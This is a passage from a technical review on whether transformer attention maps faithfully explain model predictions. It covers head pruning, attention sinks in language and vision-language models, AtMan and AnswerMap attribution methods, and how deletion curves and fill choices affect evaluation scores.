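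Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the design so that the weights would be unique for longer texts. In one version, they gave each head value vectors of 512 components and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all across ten text-classification tasks. However, their models had only one layer, so the result is weak evidence about whether a large pretrained model could use the same design.

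Even if attention weights were unique, they would apply to positions rather than words. Brunner and colleagues tested how much information about each word remains at its position in BERT, using 408 pairs of sentences. They trained a mapping from the vectors in each layer back to the input words, and could usually recover the right word, though less reliably in later layers. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector. A token's contribution to its own position shrank with depth as more information came from neighbouring tokens, but it typically remained the largest single contribution. Labelling a row of a late-layer map "film" is therefore partly justified, because the vector there can still be recognisable as "film" even when most of its content comes from other words.

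### Bracket languages

The proof above concerns one head and one input. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a whole model can vary while still solving a task completely. The task uses strings of several types of brackets, which must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model must determine the type of the last bracket that is still open.

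Wen and colleagues prove that a successful model's attention map doesn't need to highlight that bracket. They consider two-layer transformers in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its depth (the number of brackets open at that point). They show that, under some technical conditions, the second layer can predict perfectly for sequences of any length only if the contributions of matching brackets cancel out.

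The vectors for a matched pair of brackets need to cancel because "()" can be inserted many times without changing which bracket is still open. If each inserted pair added even a small vector to the total, enough pairs would outweigh the open bracket. Once the pairs cancel, the sum contains only the brackets that are still open, each tagged with its depth, and the small network after attention can identify the deepest one.

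Equal weights on every position satisfy this condition. For the string "([](", a model with equal weights adds up all four vectors. The vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, leaving those for the two round brackets, and the one at depth 2 determines the answer. The attention map would be uniform, although the model solves the task. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with uniform attention, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

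The permitted attention patterns are almost arbitrary, but the weight on an opening bracket divided by the weight on its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket supplies the query. The construction also depends on a powerful network after the attention step, and the proof uses one with six layers. If that network were much weaker, attention might have to do more of the selecting.

Training may never produce solutions that are possible in theory, so Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy on new strings of similar length, and most did not focus their attention on the last open bracket. To measure how much the attention maps varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and calculated the average squared difference between the attention matrices for one string.

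| Model | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed as in the theory | 0.24 |
| Random matrices | 2.85 |

The maps of ordinary models differed from one another almost as much as random matrices did. Training with the fixed first layer produced quite similar maps each time, at least for one way of representing the brackets, even though Wen and colleagues proved that this design allows many patterns. Most of the variation in ordinary models presumably arises because the first layer is free to move information around before the second layer attends to anything. RNNs caused the same problem in the 2019 classifiers.

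The ordinary models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the exact rule. Adding a training objective that encouraged matching pairs to cancel out improved their accuracy on long strings. The results therefore apply more to models that are good at a task than to models that have mastered it, but nearly all real language models belong to the first group. Wen and colleagues don't rule out clear attention patterns, but their results are evidence against inferring a model's method from one head's map.

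### Removing whole heads

A researcher can set an attention head's output to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this for a large English–French translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. Removing one head at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 heads, and for half of those the score improved. The full model scored 36.05, and the largest drop from removing one encoder head was 0.53.

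Many of these heads may still do useful work that other heads duplicate. Leave-one-out scores again miss this redundancy, but removing several heads together exposes it. Michel and colleagues removed about 20% of all the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads in a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences, without a noticeable loss in performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. They used gradients to choose the order of removal, which worked better than ranking heads by the damage each caused when removed alone.

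The number of heads the model needed depended heavily on the type of attention. In most layers of the translation model, a single head was enough. But when Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last layer that connects the French words to the English ones, the score dropped by 13.56 points. An alignment map from that layer at least describes a component the model needs, which is probably not true of a map from a randomly chosen encoder head.

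Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, come closest to testing whether the weights identify the important heads. For each of 48 encoder heads in a smaller translation model, they measured confidence, the average of the largest weight the head gave from each word. They compared this with the head's importance according to layer-wise relevance propagation. The two agreed "to a reasonable extent", with one clear exception. The most important head in the first layer had low confidence, so choosing heads by how sharp their maps looked would have missed it. This head tended to attend to the rarest words in a sentence. On film subtitles, its largest weight fell on one of the two rarest words in 83% of the sentences they counted.

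The comparison is limited because relevance propagation is itself an attribution method. Agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with the drop in performance from removing each head. Michel and colleagues measured that drop, but they ranked heads by gradients rather than by attention weights. Together, the two studies leave open how well a head's average attention predicts the effect of removing it.

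Voita and colleagues then trained the encoder further, with a penalty for every head it kept. On news and similar text, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, keeping 4 heads lowered the score by only 0.25 BLEU. These figures look far more dramatic than Michel and colleagues' results, but here the remaining heads could adapt to the loss of the others. The result shows that a few heads can be enough after further training, but not that the original model relied on only a few.

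The heads that survived longest mostly attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Clark and colleagues had found similar heads in BERT without claiming that the model relied on them. Voita and colleagues provide some evidence that translation models do rely on such heads. A reader has more reason to trust a head's map if the head has a consistent role across thousands of sentences and the model performs worse without it.

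A mathematical model of attention gives one possible reason for the surplus heads. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the task depends on a known number of hidden features, and the trained model needs roughly one head for each, so the others can be removed with little effect. But softmax makes every head's attention weights sum to 1, so a surplus head with nothing relevant to attend to still puts weight on irrelevant tokens, which makes the overall map noisy. Real language has no fixed list of features to count, so the model offers a mechanism but doesn't predict how many heads could be removed from a real system.

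### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Removing a head affects every word it processes. A narrower intervention blocks attention from one position to another in chosen layers by setting the score between those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Geva and colleagues used this technique in 2023 to trace how language models recall facts.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher could stop the last position from attending to "Eiffel Tower" in the first ten layers, then in the next ten, and so on. If the answer changes only when attention is blocked in the middle layers, the last position must normally get information it needs from those words in those layers. An attention map can suggest where to block attention, and blocking it then tests whether the answer depends on it.

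A block that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the word "is" may have picked up the relevant information in an earlier layer and could still pass it to the last position. Blocking also raises the other attention weights, as Serrano and Smith's removals did, so some of the change in the output could come from this extra weight.

### AtMan

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) makes attribution maps by suppressing attention. The method weakens attention to one input token in every head and layer, then measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Repeating this for each token gives a complete map. This works like occlusion but leaves the input unchanged. In the paper's example, a model continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", and suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect.

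To weaken attention to a token, Deiseroth and colleagues multiply its scores by 0.1 before softmax. The effect depends on the actual values of the scores, even though softmax weights depend only on the differences between them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a weight of 0.665, as do scores of 12, 11 and 10, or –1, –2 and –3. Multiplying the first score by 0.1 changes the token's weight to 0.25 in the first case and almost zero in the second. In the third case the weight rises to 0.83, so the method would amplify the token it was supposed to suppress. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score would always lower the weight. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried an additive version, which did slightly better when they suppressed single tokens and slightly worse with the grouping they preferred for images.

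An object in a photograph usually covers several image tokens, so suppressing one leaves the rest of the evidence in place. Grouping deals with this common kind of redundancy by suppressing all tokens with similar vectors together, but it also helps to fill in the outline of an object. A panda's ear could receive a high score because it resembles the rest of the panda, even if the model made little use of it.

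Deiseroth and colleagues tested the method on models with about 6 billion parameters. In one test, a language model answered questions about a paragraph from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and the map was supposed to highlight the answer. In the other, a vision-language model named an object in an OpenImages photograph, and the map was supposed to highlight the object. Average precision is the share of the map's total value that falls on the labelled answer or object. The last row, which is not from the paper, estimates the score of a map that gives every token the same value, based on the average size of the labelled answers and objects.

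| Method | SQuAD | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 55.2 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Same value everywhere | about 2 | about 56 |

On OpenImages, the objects cover an average of 56% of the photograph, so an uninformative map would score about 56. AtMan beat rollout by almost 22 points, but more than 12 of those points are due to rollout scoring worse than an uninformative map. AtMan scored less than 10 points better than one. Deiseroth and colleagues found that rollout put a large share of its total on the last two squares of the image, whatever they showed, and suggest this is because each token can attend only to earlier ones. They also had to adapt rollout to this kind of model.

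The SQuAD results are more informative because the answers make up only about 2% of the text. AtMan and the method of Chefer and colleagues both locate the answers well, with little difference between them. Rollout also does far better than chance. But both tests measure agreement with human labels. When the answer to a question is a phrase in the paragraph, the model probably used that phrase, so agreement is some evidence of faithfulness. Agreement is weaker evidence for photographs, where a model could recognise a boat partly from the water.

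AtMan saves memory because it doesn't compute gradients, which can more than double the memory a model requires. But it takes longer because it runs the model separately for each token. Deiseroth and colleagues report one to three seconds of computing time for a photograph with 144 image tokens, about ten times as long as the method of Chefer and colleagues takes.

### Learning which heads to trust

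*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses removals to learn which heads' weights predict the effect of removing part of a language model's context. It then relies on the weights alone, which takes less computation.

Suppose removing sentence A from a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 2.0, and removing sentence B lowers it by 0.4. One head gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.1, and another head does the reverse. Averaging the heads gives both sentences 0.3, which hides the difference between their effects. Multiplying the first head's weights by 4 and ignoring the second head predicts both effects exactly. With enough examples, a researcher could estimate a multiplier for each head and use the multipliers to predict these effects in new documents without removing any sentences.

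The quality of the multipliers is limited by the removals used to find them. If the training removals hide one sentence at a time, a fact that appears twice in a document will seem unimportant, and the heads that attend to it will get low multipliers. Random removals like those ContextCite uses would reduce this problem. The multipliers are also specific to one model, and there is no reason to expect head 7 of another model to have the same function.

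*Thought Anchors* (2025) extends the comparison to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. It compares the attention between reasoning sentences with the effects of removing and resampling them. Resampling means letting the model write a different sentence and continue from there. Resampling avoids leaving a gap in the text, but it has the same weakness as filling a hidden part of a photograph with generated content. If the model makes the same point in other words, the answer stays the same and the original sentence looks unimportant.

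### Why a head attends where it does

Even a reliable attention map doesn't show why a head attends to a word. A weight of 0.6 on "blue" could mean that the head responds to colours, to adjectives or to whichever word came before. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, worked on explaining attention patterns in 2025.

One way to do this starts from the fact that a score is a dot product. If the vector at each position is a sum of recognisable parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position:

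$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m \sum_n (a_m W^Q)\cdot(b_n W^K),$$

where $a_m$ are the parts of the vector at the attending position and $b_n$ are the parts at the position it attends to. For instance, a score of 3 might consist of 2.5 from the pair "the question asks about a colour" and "this word is a colour", and 0.5 from all the other pairs. That would be a far more specific account than the weight gives.

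Explaining why "blue" received more attention than "large" requires comparing the sums for both words, because only differences between scores affect the weights. The account also depends on finding parts that people can recognise and name correctly. It covers only where the head attends, so the content the head copies from "blue" needs a separate explanation.

### Using attention to predict an intervention

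Attention is most useful as a predictor when someone has already compared the weights with interventions on the same model and a similar task. In Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, for example, the first layer's weights predicted the effect of replacing a word much better than the last layer's weights, which people usually display.

In a new model, an attention map is better used to decide what to test. Removing each sentence of a 1,000-sentence document in turn takes 1,000 runs, while the attention weights come from the run that produced the answer. A researcher could remove only the 20 sentences with the most attention, one at a time, which takes 20 more runs. Two further runs would guard against the main errors. Removing all 20 together shows whether they matter jointly, since removing one may have no effect if another repeats it. Removing the other 980 shows whether the answer depends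 on any of them, although shortening the text this much may also affect the model in other ways.

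## Attention that lands on uninformative tokens

In many transformers, the largest attention weights fall on tokens that contribute almost nothing, so a researcher who uses attention to decide which parts of an input to test will waste runs on them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these tokens attention sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. They count a heavily attended token as a sink only if it also carries little information relevant to the task. An attention map shows only the weight, so a sink can look the same as a decisive word.

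### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head cannot give zero weight to every token. Suppose a head responds to negation and the text is "The film was good". None of the four words is a negation, so they all score 0 and each gets a weight of 0.25. The head then adds the average of four irrelevant value vectors to the token it is updating.

If the words' value vectors have length 1, adding a token at the start of the text with a score of 5 and a value vector of length 0.02 gives that token 97.4% of the weight and leaves each word with 0.7%. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.05, so it changes almost nothing. If the text becomes "The film was not good" and "not" scores 9, "not" takes 98% of the weight and the head has nearly its full effect. The added token therefore keeps the head almost inactive when "not" is absent, and a map of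 the first sentence would show that token as by far the brightest spot.

Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. Several recent models multiply the output of attention by a gate, a number computed from the input, much like the one in Xu and colleagues' captioning model. A head in these models can therefore reduce its output without a sink. Su and colleagues report that such gates weaken sinks, which gives the explanation some support.

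### Separators in BERT and first tokens in language models

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of a BERT head's attention often goes to special tokens, which are a classification token at the start and a separator after each passage. Early heads tend to attend most to the classification token, middle heads to the separator, and late heads to punctuation such as full stops. Using a norm-based measure, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that heavily weighted separators tend to have short vectors. A bright separator in an attention map therefore usually means that the head added little at that point, not that the boundary between the passages affected the answer.

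In 2023, Xiao and colleagues described the same pattern in language models, where the sink is usually the first token. According to Su and colleagues, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. But in a model built on Qwen2.5, the sink was a newline in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text.

The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its key and value stay the same whatever text follows. Researchers have proposed several mostly compatible explanations for the sink. In one, a few components of the token's vector become extremely large, its key scores highly against almost every query, and its value stays close to zero. The sink may let heads stay inactive, as in the negation example, or it may limit how much the layers mix tokens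 together. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and putting weight on a near-zero value slows this down. Some work also suggests that some sinks pass on useful information through their values, so a sink's contribution should be measured rather than assumed to be low.

In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sink token's key or its value attracts attention. In four vision-language models, whose language models have their own sinks, they blocked attention to the original sink and copied either its key or its value to another token in the prompt. Copying the key drew much more attention to that token in all four models. In one model, the token's share of attention rose from about 0.02% to at least 3%. Copying the value made almost no difference.

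Many people remove the sink from a map and rescale the remaining weights. This makes the other tokens visible but doesn't change the ratios between their weights, and Zhu and colleagues found that the direction of the sink's key affects those ratios too. Ordinary keys also have a component along or against this direction. Suppose two words would both score 1 without that component, but it adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 0.5 from the second. The first word then gets about 4.5 times as much weight as the second, even after the sink is removed.

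When Zhu and colleagues shrank this component in all keys while the models were answering, average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 and 2.7 percentage points in two models and by less than 1 point in the other two. So in at least the first two models, some of the contrast between ordinary tokens was unhelpful.

### Bright background in vision transformers

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found bright spots on empty background, such as sky or a plain wall, in the attention maps of several vision transformers. The vectors at these positions were unusually long. They held little information about their own square of the image but more about the whole image, as if the model had used uninformative squares for storage. A bright patch of sky can therefore mean that the output depends on this stored information rather than on the sky itself.

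High attention on background squares can ruin the object outlines that DINO became known for. Caron and colleagues made their masks by keeping the highest-weighted squares that together hold 60% of the attention weight. If three background squares hold that 60%, the mask consists of those three squares and misses the object.

To remove these spots, Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. A model trained with registers uses them for storage, and the spots disappear from the background. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues showed that training isn't always necessary by adding an untrained register to an already trained model and moving the unusually large activations to it. In both cases the map looks cleaner because attention has moved to tokens that the map leaves out. The attention that remains on the image may still not identify the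 evidence for the prediction.

### Image tokens that attract attention whatever the question

Vision-language models can also have attention sinks among their image tokens. Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few image tokens receive heavy attention even though they are irrelevant to the question. The researchers identified these tokens by a few unusually large components in their vectors and proposed redirecting the attention they receive to the rest of the image.

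Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten vision-language models from four families. Their main test set, V\*, asks about small details in large photographs and marks the relevant object with a box that covers 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven of the ten models, one to five sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where sinks were strongest. When they replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed nearly the same.

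The language model seems to affect how much attention goes to sinks more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B.

Zhang and colleagues compared the keys of image tokens with the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention, to find out what makes an image token a sink. They subtracted the average image key from both and measured how closely the resulting directions matched, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In models whose layers can attend to the whole prompt, image sinks typically scored between 0.95 and 1.00, while other image tokens scored close to 0. Of the six measures tested, only this one separated sinks from other tokens almost perfectly in all seven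 models. The length of a token's vector, which earlier work had used, failed to separate them in some model families.

They then edited the keys. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share of the attention on the image from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. To remove a sink, they set only the part of its key along the text sink's direction to the median for all image keys. If that direction is the first of two coordinates, a sink's key might change from (6, 0.5) to (0.05, 0.5). The table shows what this did to the four models that had strong image sinks and could attend to the whole prompt.

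| Model | Largest share on one image token | Most-attended image token is in the box | Question's attention on the text sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

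The attention that left the image sinks went back to the text sink, which is why the paper calls it "borrowed". The object in the box received no more attention than before, but it became the brightest spot because nothing else in the image now received more. The answers barely changed because the sinks had contributed little to the attention output. They held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length, because their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's.

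Zhang and colleagues also tried Kang and colleagues' idea of moving attention from the sinks to the other image tokens. Attention on the right object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed about the same in both. Too little attention on the object was therefore probably not the main cause of the errors.

### Bright spots that do contribute

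The fifth, sixth and seventh models with strong sinks were three sizes of Gemma-4, and the edit did not work on them. In most of Gemma-4's layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so a long run of image tokens puts the text sink out of reach. Image tokens appear to take its place. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of image tokens so that the whole prompt was within reach, between 37% and 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. This also made the image coarser, so the result doesn't fully isolate the cause.

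Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Removing the sinks' contribution changed the direction of that output drastically in Gemma-4 but hardly at all in the other model families. A bright spot in a Gemma-4 attention map therefore does affect what the model computes, but this doesn't show that the model uses the image content there.

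Deleting every very bright spot from a map is also a poor way to clean it. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens with more than 100 times their equal share lay inside the box, so deleting them would remove the object the question was about. Even in the Qwen3-based models, deleting bright spots brought the brightest remaining spot onto the object less than half as often as editing the keys did.

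In Qwen3-VL-2B, the key edit also changed tokens that were not sinks and created a new concentration of attention in an early layer, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Restricting the edit to later layers avoided most of this loss.

### Is the cleaned map faithful?

Zhang and colleagues write that after cleaning, "the attention map is again a record of where the model looks". Their experiments give good evidence that the sinks they removed were irrelevant to the answers in four models, but weaker evidence that the remaining bright regions were relevant.

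The brightest spot now often falls on the object in question. Even Pixtral's 16% is far above chance when the box covers less than 1% of the image. But agreement with a human label shows that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the maps in a practical use. When a model became uncertain while reasoning, they cropped the region with the most attention from the original photograph and gave it to the model as a second image. Across seven models and four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 points with the cleaned one. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one.

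This shows that the cleaned map is better at finding useful regions, but not that the model relied on them before it received the crop. The gains were largest where the first pass had discarded much of the photograph's detail. The model also gives almost the same answers with the raw and the edited weights, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments with text classifiers, so the answers can't show which map is right. A direct test would hide the part of the image where each map is brightest, hide a random region of the same size as a control, and compare how often the answer changes.

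### Choosing a layer

Averaging over layers can hide a useful map behind sinks from other layers. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, illustrate this with a photograph of a café and three prompts requesting the price of an espresso, the time, and a description. In early and final layers, the model's attention fell on nearly the same regions for all three. In middle layers, it moved to the menu board for the price prompt and to the clock for the time prompt, and it spread out for the description prompt. To measure this, Song and Yoo calculated how much the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer overlapped between prompts.

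Zhang and colleagues' results agree for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's most-attended image token was in the box for 80% of the V\* photographs in the best layer, near the middle of the network, but for none in the later layer where sinks were strongest. Choosing another layer could therefore give a much better map from this model without any editing. Pixtral is an exception, because one sink remained the most-attended image token in every layer.

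Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found instead that deep layers focus on the region containing the evidence, often even when the answer is wrong. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as deep. By Song and Yoo's own measures, the layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B least affected by sinks was layer 24 of 32, about three quarters of the way through. The models also differ, so a layer that works in one is only a starting point for another.

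Song and Yoo used their finding to steer attention. They used other vision models to select a region of each image. In one layer, they then added 5 to the scores of image tokens inside the region and subtracted 2 from the rest, which made the weight of a token inside, relative to one outside, about 1,100 times larger. With layer 24 fixed in advance, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on questions about text in photographs and from 57.1% to 62.3% on questions about objects and their relations. With a random region of the same size, accuracy was 43.1% and 57.0%, so the improvement depended on what the region contained. Accuracy changed little on the other benchmarks. Their headline gains are larger, but those come from picking the best layer separately for each benchmark, and they describe these results as an upper bound.

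Song and Yoo's result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that moving attention to the object didn't improve accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues spread the freed attention in proportion to the model's existing weights, while Song and Yoo used another model's information about where to look. The steering experiment shows that attention can influence the answer, but not that the original map accurately explained it.

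### Looking at the right place and answering correctly

A model may answer wrongly even when its attention map is sharp and falls on the right object. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three model families with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over 3,090 examples, they found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. One likely reason is that attention can be just as concentrated on a sink (an uninformative token that draws heavy attention) as on the evidence.

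The same study found that the attended regions did affect the models' accuracy, which fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points when the 30% of image tokens with the most attention were hidden. The two results are compatible because the shape of a map is different from the content of its bright regions. But 30% of a photograph is a large area, so the drop is weak evidence about the single brightest spot.

*Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, by Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines how much such results vary between inputs. According to the summary in *AnswerMap* (2026), attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others, and often no single attended region would change the answer if removed. This could be because several regions repeat the same evidence or because the model could answer without the image. Removing all the attended regions together would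 help to distinguish these explanations.

### A map built from the model's answers

*AnswerMap* avoids attention weights altogether. The method cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model each band on its own, with a question such as "is the truck in this band?". It records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The score of each square in the 8-by-8 map is the probability for its row multiplied by the probability for its column:

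$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}} .$$

If a row scores 0.9 and a column 0.8, the square where they cross scores 0.72. A map takes 16 runs, while occlusion takes 65 on the same grid. The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, so the researchers could also apply it to a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through its API.

Multiplying rows by columns causes errors when there are two matching objects. With one truck at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns score highly, so the empty top-right and bottom-left corners also get high scores.

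The researchers asked the model to point to an object, then measured how often a map ranked that point above a random square. Chance is 50%. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the figure was 82% for their method, 65% for occlusion and 38% for attention in its best layer. The attention figure is surprisingly low given that, in Zhang and colleagues' study, the most-attended image token in the best layer of a Qwen3-VL-4B model was on the object in 82% of photographs. The two studies used different photographs and may have read the weights from different tokens. Until someone explains the gap, a claim that attention does worse than chance in this model deserves caution.

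Another test covered the eight highest-scoring squares with grey and counted how often a correct answer changed. The questions were about text in photographs.

| Model | AnswerMap | Occlusion | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.4% | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.1% | 50.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, attention in the best layer had a corresponding figure of 18.8%, so AnswerMap and occlusion, which both work from the model's output, found regions that mattered far more. But AnswerMap's lead over occlusion was less than one point in three of the four models, which is too small to mean much with about 400 questions. AnswerMap's clearer advantage is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

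Occlusion measures whether the answer changes when a region is hidden, while AnswerMap measures whether the model recognises the object in a band shown alone. A model that identifies a boat partly from the water might still recognise the boat in a narrow strip, so the map would highlight the boat and leave out the water. The model may also process a long, thin strip differently from the whole photograph because the strip is an unusual image.

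The method helped only slightly as a guide for cropping. *AnswerMap* reports that adding a close-up of the highlighted region corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers out of 500, but a random close-up corrected 38% of them. The highlighted close-up also made some correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

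## How maps are scored, and what the scores show

The *AnswerMap* experiment covered the eight highest-scoring squares of each map and counted how many answers changed. The methods might have ranked differently with four squares or sixteen, so researchers often cover an image step by step and record the output after each step. Other tests retrain the model, randomise its weights, or compare the map with a region that a person has marked.

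### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher ranks the parts of an image by their scores in the map. They replace the highest-ranked part with a fill value, record the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and continue down the ranking until the whole image is replaced. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the parts in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both curves in 2018.

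Suppose that each step removes a fifth of a photograph that the model labels "dog" with a probability of 0.90. Two maps of the photograph might give these probabilities:

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

To get the area under the curve, the researcher averages each pair of neighbouring probabilities, adds the averages and multiplies the sum by the step width. The area is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.265 for map A and 0.605 for map B. A smaller area is better for deletion, because it means the probability fell sooner, while a larger area is better for insertion.

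A map affects the area only through the order in which it ranks the parts. A map that gives the face 0.9 and the ball 0.1 has the same curve as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The area also depends on how confident the model was before any parts were removed. Halving every probability in map A's row would halve the area to about 0.13, although the ranking would be no better. Comparing models therefore requires the score of a random ranking for each model.

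Redundant evidence can make a good map look bad in a deletion test. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers of satellite images, in which one type of land often fills much of the picture. In one image of farmland, the model still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.98 after they removed the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after they removed half. Any part of the field that remained was still evidence of farmland.

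They recommend removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and checking that the probability stays high. With the same fill, this produces the same images as an insertion curve in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same. Insertion tests whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction, while deletion tests whether the model can still make the prediction without them.

### Why the fill can decide the result

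No other map can beat an occlusion map at the first step of a deletion test that uses the same square size and fill. For the same reason, no method could beat leave-one-out scores when the ContextCite test removed one sentence. This is true even if the output falls because the model reacts to the fill, as ResNet-50 did when it labelled a blacked-out flatworm "crossword puzzle". The occlusion map would then highlight the places where black squares are most disruptive, and the deletion curve would appear to confirm the map.

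An audit of industrial inspection models shows how much the fill can matter. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four classifiers on small maps showing which chips failed on a semiconductor wafer. The classifiers sorted the wafers into nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge or no pattern. The researchers used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for two CNNs and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid.

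The first test replaced deleted pixels with zeros. Rollout scored 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.480 for a random order on the same model. Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on the CNNs, with 0.486 against 0.498 on ResNet-18 and 0.544 against 0.508 on DenseNet-121. RISE did far better than either method, scoring between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four models.

Jia and colleagues attribute RISE's lead to its direct probing of the model's output. But RISE and the test both hide pixels by setting them to zero, so these scores don't show how much of that lead would remain if the test filled the pixels differently.

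When Jia and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a blurred copy of the wafer, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693. It fell from first to third of the four pairs of model and method, and Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 came first with 0.559. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the model to recognise, which penalises a map that locates the cluster precisely. That is a good reason to distrust blur for wafers, but zeros aren't neutral either, because they normally mark the area outside the wafer and look out of place inside it.

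The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested the same maps with four ways of removing image patches. Its model, a vision transformer, classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The black and white fills lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The method in the last row blocks attention to the removed patches, so the model computes its output without them. All figures are deletion areas.

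| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Rollout with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention blocked | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

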